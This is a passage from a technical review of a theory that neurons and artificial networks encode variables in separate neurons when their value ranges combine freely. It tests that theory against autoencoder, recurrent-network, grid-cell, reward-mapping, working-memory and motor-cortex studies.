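In the strongly correlated models that Träuble and colleagues inspected, one unit typically followed the shared variation of the two variables and another followed variation at right angles to it, as principal component analysis would predict. At σ = 0.2 the opposite corners are practically absent, so the high score could come from dependence or from missing combinations. At σ = 0.4 the corners still occur, yet the pair is about three times as entangled as without correlation, so dependence itself matters in these models. This is compatible with the range theory, because variational autoencoders are explicitly trained to favor independent units and the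 theory's networks are not.

The effect was smaller on two other image sets, where the strongest correlation gave scores of 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 for other pairs. Mixing also did not prevent generalisation, as one model with mixed units reconstructed combinations of size and angle that it had never seen. A little extra information was enough to separate the variables. Correcting a trained model with 100 labelled images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and training on pairs of images that differed in one variable often produced perfect disentanglement.

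Roth and colleagues instead changed the objective from independence to factorised support. For each pair of units, their method forms every combination of the values in a batch of images and finds the combination furthest from any real data point. Training penalises that distance. The next table gives median scores on Shapes3D, out of 100, for the extent to which each unit helps predict only one variable.

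| Correlation in training data | β-variational autoencoder | Support penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
| One pair | 71.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| One variable with all others | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 |

The support penalty helped in every case. On MPI3D, a set of images of a real robot arm, the best results came from switching the independence terms off entirely, though scores stayed low, at 32.8 or less. Increasing β also made the support more factorised but reduced disentanglement. Roth and colleagues attribute this reduction to the false assumption of independence.

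These results make factorised support a better training target than independence, but they don't show that models work with dependent variables as long as every combination occurs. Roth and colleagues correlated pairs with σ = 0.1, which gives an opposite corner a relative weight of e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²², so no training set would contain it. They therefore trained the units towards a factorised support that the training variables lacked, and the falling scores may reflect missing combinations as well as correlation. Dorrell and colleagues' comparison of removing corners with other changes is a more direct test.

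### Other criteria for correlated variables

Recent work suggests that a network can keep variables apart even without the corners if its objective favours separation in another way. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) rewards a model for finding parts that it can recombine into valid images under rules fixed in advance. On Shapes3D with Roth and colleagues' pairwise correlations, the model's disentanglement score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80. That drop may be due to chance, since there were three training runs per condition, with standard deviations of up to 0.1. The range theory describes networks that minimise energy, so this result limits the theory's scope but does not refute it.

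*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines variables by how they act on the observations, and its guarantees for recovering groups of variables hold even if the variables are statistically dependent. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) is closer to the support view. It finds that recovery is generally not guaranteed when the variables are dependent, but that knowing their support restores the guarantee, up to the support's own symmetries. If the support is a square, these symmetries only swap the variables or reverse their direction. If it is a disc, they include any rotation, which matches the linear theory, where modular and mixed codes tie.

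A competing criterion still relies on probabilities. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) requires the representations of two attributes to be independent once a hidden variable, called the mode, is known. Suppose the mode is the place, and all farm photographs show cows on grass while all desert photographs show camels on sand. Separate representations of animal and ground would meet this criterion, since neither attribute varies within a place and the two are therefore trivially independent. They would fail the criterion based on support because half of the possible combinations of animal and ground never occur.

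All three of Dorrell and colleagues' feedforward tests used small networks or synthetic images, and the experimenters knew the variables in advance. Natural data don't come with a list of variables, and whether a corner is missing can depend on which variables one chooses. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* gives the example of an object's position, which can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and angle. If objects appear anywhere on a disc, every distance occurs with every angle, but the corners of the horizontal and vertical ranges are empty. The range theory would then predict modular neurons for distance and angle, but might predict mixed neurons for the horizontal and vertical coordinates.

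## Recurrent networks, frequencies and grid modules

A recurrent network's state at each moment depends on its state a moment earlier. Its source variables are signals that change over time, such as an animal's heading as it walks. Together, these signals trace a path through the possible combinations of their values, and that path is their joint range.

### Two oscillating signals

Dorrell and colleagues began with a linear network that must output two cosines with frequencies ω₁ and ω₂. It updates its activity by

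z(t + Δt) = Wz(t) + b,  z ≥ 0

Without input, such a network can only produce signals that grow, decay or oscillate steadily, and only steady oscillations are useful for a task that never ends. To keep producing a cosine, the network must also track the matching sine, because cos(t + Δt) = cos t cos Δt − sin t sin Δt. Each frequency is therefore a circular variable, like a compass heading, and a modular neuron may encode both its sine and its cosine.

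Training penalises squared activity, readout weights and recurrent weights. The squared recurrent weights add up to at least 2 for each frequency, so a strong enough penalty leaves only the two frequencies that the task requires. Keeping these two frequencies in separate neurons never increases the weight penalties. Whether mixing them is better therefore depends on activity energy, as it did in the autoencoder.

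Take frequencies 1 and 2, and let x = cos t and y = cos 2t. Then

y = 2x² − 1

so the pair moves along a parabola. It reaches the corners (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but never (−1, −1) or (1, −1). Both signals have a mean of zero and a minimum of −1, and they are uncorrelated, so the ellipse in Theorem 2.2 is a circle of radius 1. The region inside the parabola is too narrow at the bottom to contain it. At x = ½, the circle extends down to −0.87 and the region only to −0.5, so the best code mixes the two frequencies.

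A neuron that uses this gap is

z = cos t + ¼ cos 2t + ¾

When cos t is at its lowest, cos 2t is at its highest and cancels part of the dip. A neuron that combines the two therefore needs an offset of only ¾, whereas separate neurons with the same weights need offsets of 1 and ¼.

With frequencies 1 and √2, the path never closes. By Kronecker's theorem, it eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point of the square, including all four corners. At t = 5π, for example, the two cosines are −1 and −0.975, near the corner (−1, −1). A mixed neuron therefore needs the full sum of the offsets, and the best code is modular.

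The table compares neurons that give the two cosines weights of 1 and ¼, with whichever sign needs the smaller offset. Mixed and separate neurons have the same variances, so the comparison depends only on the offsets.

| Frequencies | Offset of mixed neuron | Squared | Total for separate neurons | Lower energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.06 | Mixed |
| 1 and 3 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.06 | Mixed |
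| 2 and 3 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.06 | Separate |
| 1 and √2 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.06 | Separate |

Dorrell and colleagues proved that the best code mixes two frequencies whenever one is a whole-number multiple n of the other. Their published proof has sign errors, so the mixtures it uses don't lower the offset, but the result holds. A neuron that combines cos t with cos nt can reduce the total squared offset by 2/n² if the smaller weight has magnitude 1/n² and the right sign. The reduction is 0.5 for n = 2 but only 0.02 for n = 10, so a network gains little from mixing a frequency with a high multiple of it.

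### Ratios such as 2:3

For rational ratios that are not whole numbers, such as 2:3, the pair follows a closed curve that misses some corners. Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that the best code is still modular, and results from their trained networks support this. Their proof covers only neurons that combine the two cosines without a phase shift. It also excludes ratios that include a 2, because its last step would then divide by cos(π/2), which is zero.

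The circle test shows that the best code for the ratio 2:3 is modular. The curve (cos 2t, cos 3t) reaches both corners on the right, so only the left side needs checking. The lower left quarter of the circle consists of the points (−cos θ, −sin θ), with θ between 0 and 90 degrees. At the same height, the curve reaches a horizontal position of −cos(2θ/3), which is further left. The upper half is a mirror image, so the curve's convex hull contains the whole circle. A similar comparison works for every phase shift. For other ratios of this kind, the general claim is still a conjecture supported by simulations.

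These results assume that the task runs forever. Over a limited time, a ratio close to a whole number has the same effect as the whole number. With frequencies 1 and 2.01, the second signal drifts by 0.01 radians per unit of time from a signal with frequency exactly 2. The path therefore stays near the parabola for many cycles, and a mixed neuron can still save energy.

### Oscillations in trained networks

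To test the frequency results, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear networks of 16 units on regular pulses at two frequencies. The networks had to output a cosine at each frequency, with penalties on negative activity, squared activity and weights. In the harmonic pairs, one frequency was always twice the other. The rational pairs used whole numbers from 1 to 20, and the irrational pairs combined a multiple of π with a square root.

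A second set of networks used ReLU units and had to output cosines at the sum and the difference of the two pulse frequencies. The slower output is the "beat" and the faster one the "carrier". This task requires multiplying signals, which a linear network can't do:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The theory applies to the outputs here. Pulses at frequencies 3 and 1 give outputs at 4 and 2, which should mix, while pulses at 5 and 1 give outputs at 6 and 4, which should separate.

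To score modularity, they measured the amplitude of each neuron's oscillation at the two output frequencies and used these amplitudes in place of information in the CInfoM formula. A neuron with activity cos t + ¼ cos 2t + ¾ has 80% of its total oscillation amplitude at one frequency, so it scores 0.6.

In both kinds of network, neurons separated two frequencies when their ratio was irrational or a fraction, and mixed them when they were harmonic, meaning one was a whole multiple of the other. The paper plots the scores for ten frequency pairs without giving numbers. ReLU networks showed the same pattern, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on linearity. However, a ratio of 2 gives the largest saving of any whole-number ratio, so these experiments don't show whether networks also mix more distant multiples.

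### Teacher and student networks

Pure oscillations are unusually regular. To test less predictable signals, Dorrell and colleagues trained "student" networks to reproduce the output of randomly connected "teacher" networks. Each teacher had two hidden units, whose activities served as the source variables. Each student had 64 ReLU units and was trained with penalties on squared activity and weights.

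The experimenters needed to control which pairs of values the teacher's units took without disrupting its dynamics. At each time step, they computed where many copies of the teacher would go without input. They then drew the same number of points from the distribution they wanted, matched each copy to a nearby point, and calculated the input that would move it there. Because the points were close to where the copies would have gone anyway, the inputs could stay small. Each student learned from 10,000 sequences made this way.

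They changed the joint distribution in three ways. Removing corners made the students' neurons mixed. Making the corners sparser, without emptying them at first, also increased mixing, but more slowly. Correlating the two variables while preserving the corners left the neurons largely modular. These results also appear only as curves.

The teacher's output weights rotated its two variables, so the students' targets did not show which directions belonged to single teacher units. This test is therefore harder than autoencoding variables that are already separate. The effect of sparse corners does not match the strict corner condition, but it fits a network that allows some errors on rare points.

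### Why grid cells come in modules

A rat has only a few grid modules. Grid cells in the same module share a lattice, shifted to different positions, and together their firing fields cover the floor. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that these cells support path integration. The most precise evidence is that removing one type of glutamate receptor from brain areas that include the entorhinal cortex disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells, and the animals became worse at path integration.

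The shifted copies make path integration simple. If one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell is the one whose lattice lies one step further north. This rule works wherever the animal is. If the cells' firing fields were scattered irregularly, the network would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells.

A single module can't distinguish places one lattice spacing apart, but several modules together can. Suppose an animal in a corridor has one module of three cells that repeats every 3 steps and another of four cells that repeats every 4 steps. Together, these seven cells identify 12 positions. Modules that repeat every 3 and every 6 steps have nine cells but identify only 6 positions, because the position within the 6-step pattern already determines the position within the 3-step pattern.

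Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, turned these ideas into an optimisation problem. For every movement Δx, they required a fixed matrix T that updates the population's activity g, whatever the starting position x:

g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x)

This makes each neuron's tuning a constant plus a sum of waves across the floor. They required nonnegative firing and limited each neuron's activity, then searched these codes for the one that best distinguished the positions an animal visits. In the solution, every neuron belonged to one of three modules with roughly hexagonal lattices.

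In this theory, adding harmonics to a neuron's wave raises its lowest values and reduces the offset, as in the example with frequencies 1 and 2. Across the population, however, unrelated frequencies are more useful because their patterns coincide less often. Dorrell and colleagues counted even 3:2 as a simple ratio to avoid, although under the range theory, frequencies with that ratio belong in separate neurons. The claims are compatible because the earlier theory explains which frequencies a population should contain, while the range theory explains how to divide them among neurons.

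That division was the less rigorous part of the earlier argument. The range paper supplies the missing justification by observing that non-harmonic waves are range independent, so an efficient code should put them in different neurons.

Theorem 2.1 also explains why one grid cell can combine several waves. The simplest hexagonal pattern is a sum of three waves whose directions are 60 degrees apart. Any two of them can take every combination of values, but together they determine the third, so the sum of the three cosines never falls below −1.5, although each can reach −1. A single neuron that combines the waves therefore has a squared offset of 2.25, while three separate neurons have a total of 3, so mixing the waves saves energy. Two modules with unrelated lattices have no such constraint between them.

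### How much of this is a prediction

Researchers reported grid modules in 2012, ten years before *Actionable Neural Representations*, so the account explains a known result. The range paper also takes the non-harmonic frequencies from the earlier theory and doesn't derive the number of modules or their spacings.

Still, not every efficiency theory could have supplied this explanation. Dorrell and Whittington show that several favour place cells when no path integration is required. Others produce hexagonal firing but without the shifted copies. One influential family of these gives lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which recordings do not show. In their review, multiple modules appear only in theories that combine path integration, biological constraints and a nonlinear measure of how well the code distinguishes positions. However, both reviewers helped develop theories of this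 kind.

Spacing ratios could provide a more independent test. *An Efficient Coding Theory for a Dynamic Trajectory Predicts non-Uniform Allocation* (2016) assumes that modules exist and calculates the best spacings for tracking a moving animal. The calculated ratio between neighbouring modules' spacings approaches √2 for the smallest modules. Because √2 is irrational, neighbours should stay separate. But if two successive ratios were exactly √2, modules two steps apart would differ in spacing by a factor of 2. If their lattices also had the same orientation, the range theory would predict cells that combine them. It would not predict such cells if the orientations differed or the ratios were far enough from √2, so a test would have to measure both orientations and ratios.

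Some entorhinal cells also mix variables that the range theory predicts will be encoded separately. Conjunctive grid cells fire on a lattice, but only when the animal faces a certain direction, even though an animal can usually face any direction at any place. In the leading circuit models, these cells shift activity from one grid cell to the next as the animal moves. Dorrell and Whittington list conjunctive cells among the features that theories of optimal coding have not yet explained.

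### When changing activity costs energy

The range theory treats neurons as interchangeable and penalizes them for how much they fire. Vastola and Gershman (2026), in *Temporal Smoothness Constraints on Efficient Neurobiological Codes Imply Temporal Specialization*, consider neurons that respond at different speeds and add a penalty for rapid variation. They argue that this penalty is realistic because a neuron needs more ion channels, and so more energy, to respond faster.

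In their model, each neuron adds up the recent history of one changing stimulus. Its filter φₙ(t) gives the weight of the stimulus a time t ago, and its time constant τₙ is larger for slower neurons. The energy cost is

C = Σₙ (τₙ²/2) ∫ [a(t) φₙ′(t)² + b(t) φₙ(t)²] dt

The term with φₙ′, the filter's rate of change, penalises rapid variation, and the other term penalises the filter's size. The functions a and b set the relative importance of the two terms. The best code minimises C − βI, where I is the information the population carries about the stimulus and β is the value of that information. Each filter has a fixed overall size.

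When β is large, the filters must not overlap, and slower neurons have more slowly varying filters. In the simplest case, with a = 1 and b = 0, the filters are a constant and the cosines cos(πt/T), cos(2πt/T) and so on, where T is the length of the history. For two neurons with time constants 2 and 1, assigning the constant filter to the slow neuron and the first cosine to the fast one gives a loss of 0.5, in units of π²/T². The reverse assignment gives 2, and a 45-degree mixture of the two filters gives 1.25.

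If both time constants are 1, all three arrangements have a smoothness penalty of 0.5. The penalty therefore favours specialisation only when neurons differ in speed. Specialisation also requires a strong enough demand for information. With a noise variance of 1, the two neurons with unequal time constants have identical filters when β is below 2.4 in the same units, partly overlapping filters up to about 5.3, and separate filters above that. The upper threshold rises without limit as the time constants become more similar.

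In this model, the neurons' speeds determine which mixture is best, as nonnegativity does in the range theory. The model does not use nonnegative firing or missing corners. Its stimulus is random noise, and filters that do not overlap give statistically independent responses.

A penalty on changing activity would not alter the range theory's result for interchangeable neurons. A constant offset adds nothing to this penalty, and the average squared rate of change of cos t + ¼ cos 2t is 0.625, the same as the total for separate neurons. Mixing is therefore still favoured because it needs a smaller offset. If one neuron were much slower than the other, the penalty could outweigh this advantage and separate even harmonic signals.

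Vastola and Gershman tested their theory only mathematically and numerically. They doubt that real populations use cosine filters of arbitrarily high frequency, since even filters with three phases are rare on short time scales in early visual areas. Testing the theory in neural recordings would require measuring each neuron's time constant as well as its tuning.

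## Conflicting brain recordings of space, reward and working memory

Neuroscientists long assumed that grid cells encode space regardless of what an animal finds there. Two groups tested this by teaching rats where to find food, and *Science* published both papers in the same March 2019 issue. According to Dorrell and colleagues, the results conflict because grid cells stayed purely spatial in one study but mixed space with reward in the other. They attribute the difference to which combinations of place and reward the rats could encounter.

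### Two studies of rewarded places

Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo (*Remembered Reward Locations Restructure Entorhinal Spatial Maps*, 2019) recorded from the medial entorhinal cortex of seven rats in two arenas that differed in wall colour and scent. In one arena, the rats foraged for scattered food. In the other, they had learned to run to a particular zone for food when they heard a sound, and they foraged between these trials. The spatial maps changed to incorporate the remembered zone, which let the researchers estimate a rat's position from its neural activity more accurately near the reward.

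In *The Entorhinal Cognitive Map is Attracted to Goals*, Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019) recorded from four rats on a "cheeseboard", a disc 120 cm across with 177 small wells. Each day they hid food in three randomly chosen wells, and the rats learned the locations over about 40 trials. Before and after learning, the rats explored the board for 15 to 20 minutes with no food on it. The researchers compared these probe sessions to see whether learning had moved a cell's firing fields, the patches of floor where it fires. The analysis covered 13 days and 262 entorhinal cells, including 56 grid cells.

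In 89% of the grid cells, at least one field moved significantly towards a goal. Fields close to a goal generally moved most, and those more than about 30 cm away moved little towards it, but distance explained only a small part of the variation (correlation −0.19). The number, size and spacing of the fields did not change significantly, so learning distorted the lattice locally without changing its overall scale.

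A rat that has learned where food is spends more time there, which could distort a cell's firing map even if its tuning stayed the same. To check for this, Boccara and colleagues modelled each cell's firing in the first probe from the rat's position, heading and speed, then used the model to simulate how the cell would have fired along the rat's path in the second. They also resampled the data so that each part of the board had equal weight in both probes. The movement of firing fields towards goals remained significant against both controls.

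| | Butler and colleagues | Boccara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 7 | 4 |
| Rewarded places | A fixed zone, signalled by a sound | Three hidden wells, new each day |
| Scattered food in the same arena | Yes, between trials | No, during the daily task |
| Comparison | Foraging arena with task arena | Same board before and after learning |
| Main effect | Map restructured, with better position estimates near the reward | Fields moved towards goals |

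### The range explanation

Whittington and colleagues had already suggested that where the rewards were placed explains the difference. Their theory predicts that separate neurons encode reward and position when the two are statistically independent, but they were not independent in either study. Even in Butler's task arena, food was much more likely in some places than in others.

Dorrell and colleagues argue that an energy-efficient code separates variables if they are range independent, meaning that their extreme values occur in every combination. Butler's rats also foraged for scattered food, so they could encounter every combination of their own place and the reward's place. In Boccara's experiment, the goals stayed in the same wells all day, so a rat's place on the board determined its distance and direction from every goal. An energy-efficient code should therefore separate place from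 reward for Butler's rats but may mix them for Boccara's.

They tested this reasoning in linear recurrent networks with nonnegative activity and penalties on energy. Each network received a sequence of moves through a room and had to report its own position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was always at one of two fixed places. They varied the proportion of the second kind of room from one network to another.

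As long as some rooms had random rewards, the network developed separate spatial cells and reward-vector cells, which respond to the displacement from the reward. Neurons mixed the two variables only when every room had fixed rewards. In Whittington and colleagues' earlier simulation with fixed objects, the variables were statistically dependent and some combinations of their values never occurred. Here, when training included both kinds of room, reward and position were dependent but every combination occurred, although some can be very rare. If one room in ten is random and a room has 100 possible reward sites, each site other than the two fixed ones holds the reward in only 0.1% of rooms.

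The choice of variables matters because the rat's place and the reward's place can vary freely, but the network had to report the displacement between them. A rat at the west end of a walled corridor can never have a reward to its west, so some extreme combinations of place and displacement cannot occur, even if food can be anywhere. Suppose the rat and the reward are equally likely to be at any point of a corridor of length 1, and displacement means how far east of the rat the reward lies. Place and displacement then add up to the reward's place. For a neuron that weights them equally, Theorem 2.1 compares 0.08 with 1.25, so the best linear code of place and displacement would mix them.

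The problem disappears if the network represents place and displacement by repeating waves, as in the theory of grid modules. If the wavelengths are at most the length of the corridor, every phase of the place wave can occur with every phase of the displacement wave. So whether the two variables are range independent depends on how the network represents them, as well as on where the experimenter puts the food.

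### How well the explanation fits the rats

The contrast between the two studies may be smaller than the explanation requires. Dorrell and colleagues describe Butler's grids as rotated but still purely spatial. A rotation of the whole lattice fits that description, because each cell still fires according to position within a session. But some of the reported changes were local. The Simons Foundation's *Grid Cells Encode Both Meaning and Position* (2019) reports that firing increased in Butler's experiment, with the increase peaking near the reward. Nautilus' *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain’s Map of the World* reports that both groups found that reward training deformed the rats' grid maps. If the same cells fired differently near a place because it was rewarded, their activity depended on both position and reward, so they were not strictly modular.

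It is also unclear over what period a brain would register which combinations occur. The goals in Boccara's experiment were fixed within a day but changed between days, so over several days a rat would meet goals in different parts of the board and the range of combinations would grow. The explanation works only if the entorhinal code adapts to each day's goals. The proportion of cells with their strongest fields at goals rose gradually during each day's learning, which gives this some support. But the next morning, entorhinal fields were still concentrated around the previous day's goals, so the code did not fully reset each day.

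Three of Boccara's four rats also explored an open field every day, with pellet dust and crumbs scattered over it. In most sessions this was a disc of the same size and material as the cheeseboard, but without wells. If it counts as a room with random rewards, these rats resemble the simulated networks that experienced both kinds of room, and the simulation predicts separate coding. Contrary to that prediction, the grid cells had less regular lattices on the cheeseboard than in the open field. The brain may treat the two as separate environments, each with its own range of combinations, but then Butler's separate foraging arena cannot explain the results in the task arena either. The explanation would have to depend on the foraging between trials.

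Apart from the range of rewards, the experiments also differed in how much the rats had to learn. Boccara's rats had to learn and remember three new places every day, while Butler's rats returned to a familiar zone when they heard a sound. This could explain why fields moved more noticeably on the cheeseboard. Consistent with this, Boccara and colleagues found that cells increased their firing at goals more on days when the rats remembered the goals better. The correlation across sessions is 0.77 in their main text but 0.7 in a figure caption.

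The two studies also compared grid fields differently. Boccara and colleagues matched individual fields before and after learning on the same board, pairing only fields within 20 cm of each other, which makes small local movements easy to detect. Butler's comparison was between two different arenas, where a grid can rotate or shift as a whole, so its fields have no obvious pairing. Butler's free-foraging controls help to separate the effect of the task from that of the arena, but the comparison still does not match individual fields. Applying a single analysis to both datasets would show how much of the disagreement comes from method.

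Another possibility is that the brain represents important places in more detail. Manu Madhav, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University who was not involved in either study, suggested in Nautilus that a changed map might make it easier for a rat to navigate to the reward. Under this explanation, coding should be more precise near rewards in both experiments, whether or not food sometimes appears elsewhere. That fits both the better position estimates in Butler's study and the accumulation of fields at Boccara's goals. The explanation can account for the recordings without assuming that reward and place separated, though it does not explain why they ever would.

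An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the board, the goals and the training the same and varying only whether food occasionally appeared in other wells. According to the range theory, a small proportion of such trials should be enough to prevent mixing, provided the rats treat them as part of the same task. If the map instead reflects how important each place is, these few trials should make little difference. Neither of the 2019 studies made this comparison, and Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge that experimental validation is clearly needed.

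Experimenters can move a reward while keeping the surroundings constant. In *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, mice ran along a track on which the reward changed location. About 21% of place cells in the hippocampus kept a stable field, and 5% had fields that followed the reward. Another 16% had fields that were more than 50 cm from the reward but still changed location. A test of range independence would also need matched animals that encountered different sets of combinations, because moving the reward changes what the animals must learn as well as what they can encounter.

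### Two items in working memory

In *Don't Cut Corners* (2024), the first preprint of the range paper, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues applied the theory to a second disagreement, about the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that hold several items in memory. When one item changes, the neural population's activity moves along certain directions in activity space, which together form that item's subspace. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other.

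In an experiment by Xie and colleagues (2022), monkeys saw a sequence of dots and, after a delay, looked at the dots' locations in the same order. The subspaces for successive dots were clearly not orthogonal. Panichello and Buschman (2021) showed monkeys two coloured squares, one above the other. After a delay, a cue indicated which colour to report, and the monkeys responded by looking at a point on a colour wheel. The subspaces for the two colours were orthogonal.

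Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference to how the experimenters chose the items. Panichello and Buschman chose the two colours independently, so any pair could occur. Xie and colleagues sampled the dots without replacement, so no location appeared twice in a sequence.

A small version of the task shows why this could matter. Let a dot appear at −1, 0 or 1 along a line, and let s₁ and s₂ be the locations of two successive dots. With independent sampling, the nine pairs form the full 3 × 3 grid, for which the best code is modular. Without replacement, the pairs (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) disappear:

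| Sampling | Covariance | Lowest s₁ + s₂ | Left side for w = (1, 1) | Right side | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | −2 | 4 | 2 | Modular |
| Without replacement | −0.33 | −1 | 0.33 | 2 | Mixed |

The missing pairs save no energy for a neuron whose weights have opposite signs, because (−1, 1) and (1, −1) still occur. The mixed neurons that save energy therefore prefer the same side of the line for both dots. Their weights bring the directions for the two dots closer together, so in this example the missing pairs favour overlapping subspaces as well as mixed neurons.

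To model the full tasks, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks with nonnegative activity to recall two inputs after a delay. Networks trained on dots sampled without replacement had overlapping subspaces and fitted Xie's data better than networks trained on dots sampled with replacement or on correlated items. Networks trained on independently chosen colours had orthogonal subspaces. Dorrell and colleagues also remeasured the overlap in Xie's recordings, using a measure inspired by Panichello and Buschman's because they considered other measures biased. This reanalysis makes it less likely that the two groups' results differ only because of their methods.

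The models did not reproduce the exact angles between the subspaces in Xie's data, and their results depended on how the network received the items. For Xie's task, Dorrell and colleagues took the encoding of single dots from the prefrontal recordings, which makes the fit less independent of the data. For the colour task, they assumed that two numbers describe each colour.

Differences between the tasks other than sampling could instead explain the conflicting results. Xie's monkeys saw locations one after another and had to report all of them in order, whereas Panichello and Buschman's monkeys saw two colours together and reported one. Either the order or the type of response could affect how the brain arranges the items. To test the sampling explanation directly, Dorrell and colleagues propose swapping the sampling rules and leaving the tasks otherwise unchanged. The theory predicts that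 the overlapping subspaces would then become orthogonal and the orthogonal ones would overlap.

Even if this prediction succeeded, single neurons might still encode more than one item. In the earlier photograph example, animal and ground had orthogonal directions even though both neurons mixed them. Similarly, about 20% of the colour-tuned neurons in Panichello and Buschman's recordings responded to both colours, whereas the range theory predicts that none should. Dorrell and colleagues accept that this may be a flaw in their theory, but suggest that the mixed neurons might instead be a separate population with a different computational role.

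The first preprint also considers prefrontal neurons that combine an image with the time since it appeared. Warden and Miller (2010) recorded from monkeys that remembered two images separated by fixed delays. Mikkelsen and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the recordings and found that many neurons were nonlinearly selective for image and time. Dorrell and colleagues obtained similar neurons from a linear network trained only to recall two inputs in order, which did not require combining image and time nonlinearly. They add that the neurons look nonlinear partly because the analysis treats time as one steadily increasing number. If each moment is treated as a separate variable, the same neurons could count as linearly mixed.

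### Preparing and moving

Motor cortex provides a similar case. In a delayed-reach task, a monkey sees a target, waits, and then reaches for it. Neurons are active while the monkey prepares the reach, but this activity does not move the arm. Elsayed and colleagues (2016) found that preparatory and movement activity occupy orthogonal subspaces. These subspaces are aligned in most recurrent networks trained on the same kind of task, but a modelling study that Dorrell and colleagues cite found orthogonal subspaces in networks trained to make two reaches in quick succession.

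Dorrell and colleagues explain this by whether preparation and movement overlap. With a single reach, the preparatory and movement signals are never active together, which rules out many combinations of the two. With two rapid reaches, a network must prepare the second while it performs the first, so those combinations can occur.

They trained networks on simple versions of these tasks and measured how much of the preparatory activity lay in the movement subspace. The preparatory and movement subspaces were aligned after training on single reaches, but close to orthogonal after training on two overlapping reaches. In a control where the cue for the second reach arrived only after the first reach had ended, the subspaces were again aligned, so the number of reaches cannot be the cause of the near-orthogonality, at least in these networks.

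It is harder to derive the alignment from the theorem. Let p be −1 when the network is preparing a reach to the left, 1 when it is preparing one to the right and 0 otherwise, and let m describe the current movement in the same way. If preparation and movement never overlap, p or m is always zero. The following neurons then never go negative:

z₁ = p + m + 1,  z₂ = p − m + 1

The squared offsets of the two mixed neurons add up to 2. Two modular neurons with the same total squared weights, √2(p + 1) and √2(m + 1), have squared offsets that add up to 4. Mixing therefore saves energy, as the theory predicts. But the mixed code's directions for preparation and movement, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles. So in this example, the missing combinations produce mixed neurons without aligning the subspaces.

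This differs from the example of dots sampled without replacement, where only neurons with weights of the same sign could save energy. The alignment in the single-reach networks probably also depends on something else, such as the recurrent connections that turn preparation into movement. These simulations are good evidence that overlap matters, but they support the energy argument less directly than the simulations of reward and position do.

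The explanation also applies more to the models than to the brain. Animals regularly prepare one movement while making another, so Dorrell and colleagues doubt that any animal's motor cortex has only ever done one at a time. They can explain why networks trained on single reaches differ from the brain, but they have no group of animals without this overlap for comparison.

The main text of the ICLR 2025 version leaves out the working-memory and motor cases. It keeps the comparison of Butler's and Boccara's studies, the simulation with rewards, and an argument that some neurons only appear to mix variables.

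### Modular neurons that look mixed

In that argument, the cause is a variable the experimenter has not measured. Dorrell and colleagues trained a linear recurrent network to track its displacement from three objects as it moved north, south, east or west through many rooms. The objects were in random positions in half of the rooms and clustered along a randomly placed line in the other half. Their positions were therefore correlated, but every combination could occur, and each neuron in the trained network encoded only one object.

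The neurons that encoded the third object appeared mixed only when the analysis left that object out.

A simplified version makes the error easy to calculate. Three objects are each on the left (0) or the right (1) of a room, at positions s₁, s₂ and s₃. In half of the rooms their positions are independent, and in the other half all three are on the same side. A modular neuron encodes the third object's position, z = s₃. The table shows the neuron's average activity when the experimenter records only s₁ and s₂.

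| First object, s₁ | Second object, s₂ | Average activity of z = s₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.17 |
| Left | Right | 0.50 |
| Right | Left | 0.50 |
| Right | Right | 0.83 |

These averages fit the equation (1 + 2s₁ + 2s₂)/6 exactly. A regression on the two known objects would therefore give them equal weights and classify the neuron as linearly mixed. Adding the third object to the regression would reduce both weights to zero.

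More recordings of the same kind would not correct the error, but moving all the objects independently could. The neuron's average activity would then be 0.5 in every row and the apparent mixing would vanish, while a neuron that really combined the two known objects would still show mixing. The variation around the averages could also help reveal the error. When the known objects are on opposite sides, the neuron in the example has an activity of either 0 or 1, never 0.5. In real recordings, this would appear as more variability than the neuron's ordinary noise can explain, although an experimenter would still have to find its source.

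Dorrell and colleagues raise this possibility for neurons that Hardcastle and colleagues (2017) found in the entorhinal cortex. Many appeared to combine position, heading and speed. The statistical model behind such findings, which Boccara and colleagues also used for their control, adds up a contribution from each variable and takes the exponential of the sum. It can compare only the variables the experimenter supplies. Suppose a neuron's activity tracks a rat's alertness, and the rat is more alert when it runs fast or crosses the open centre of an arena. The model could then attribute that activity to speed and position, though the neuron directly encodes neither.

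The simulation shows that such errors can happen, but it doesn't estimate how often they do. To show that one of Hardcastle's neurons only appears mixed, a researcher would need to find a plausible hidden variable and show that the neuron's tuning to the measured variables disappears once the analysis includes that variable. A theory's prediction of modular neurons is not enough reason to assume a hidden variable, and Dorrell and colleagues accept that many of Hardcastle's neurons are mixed.

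There is good reason to accept that cells tuned to both position and velocity really do mix the two, as with the conjunctive grid cells described earlier. Dorrell and colleagues cite Vollan and colleagues (2025) for clear evidence that these cells help update the grid code as the animal moves. Flies have analogous neurons that update the representation of their heading when they turn.

Dorrell and colleagues conclude that their theory now covers all known results on the modularity of grid cells. However, it does not account for cells that combine a grid code with velocity unless it also includes the computation those cells perform.

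## Mixing that serves computation

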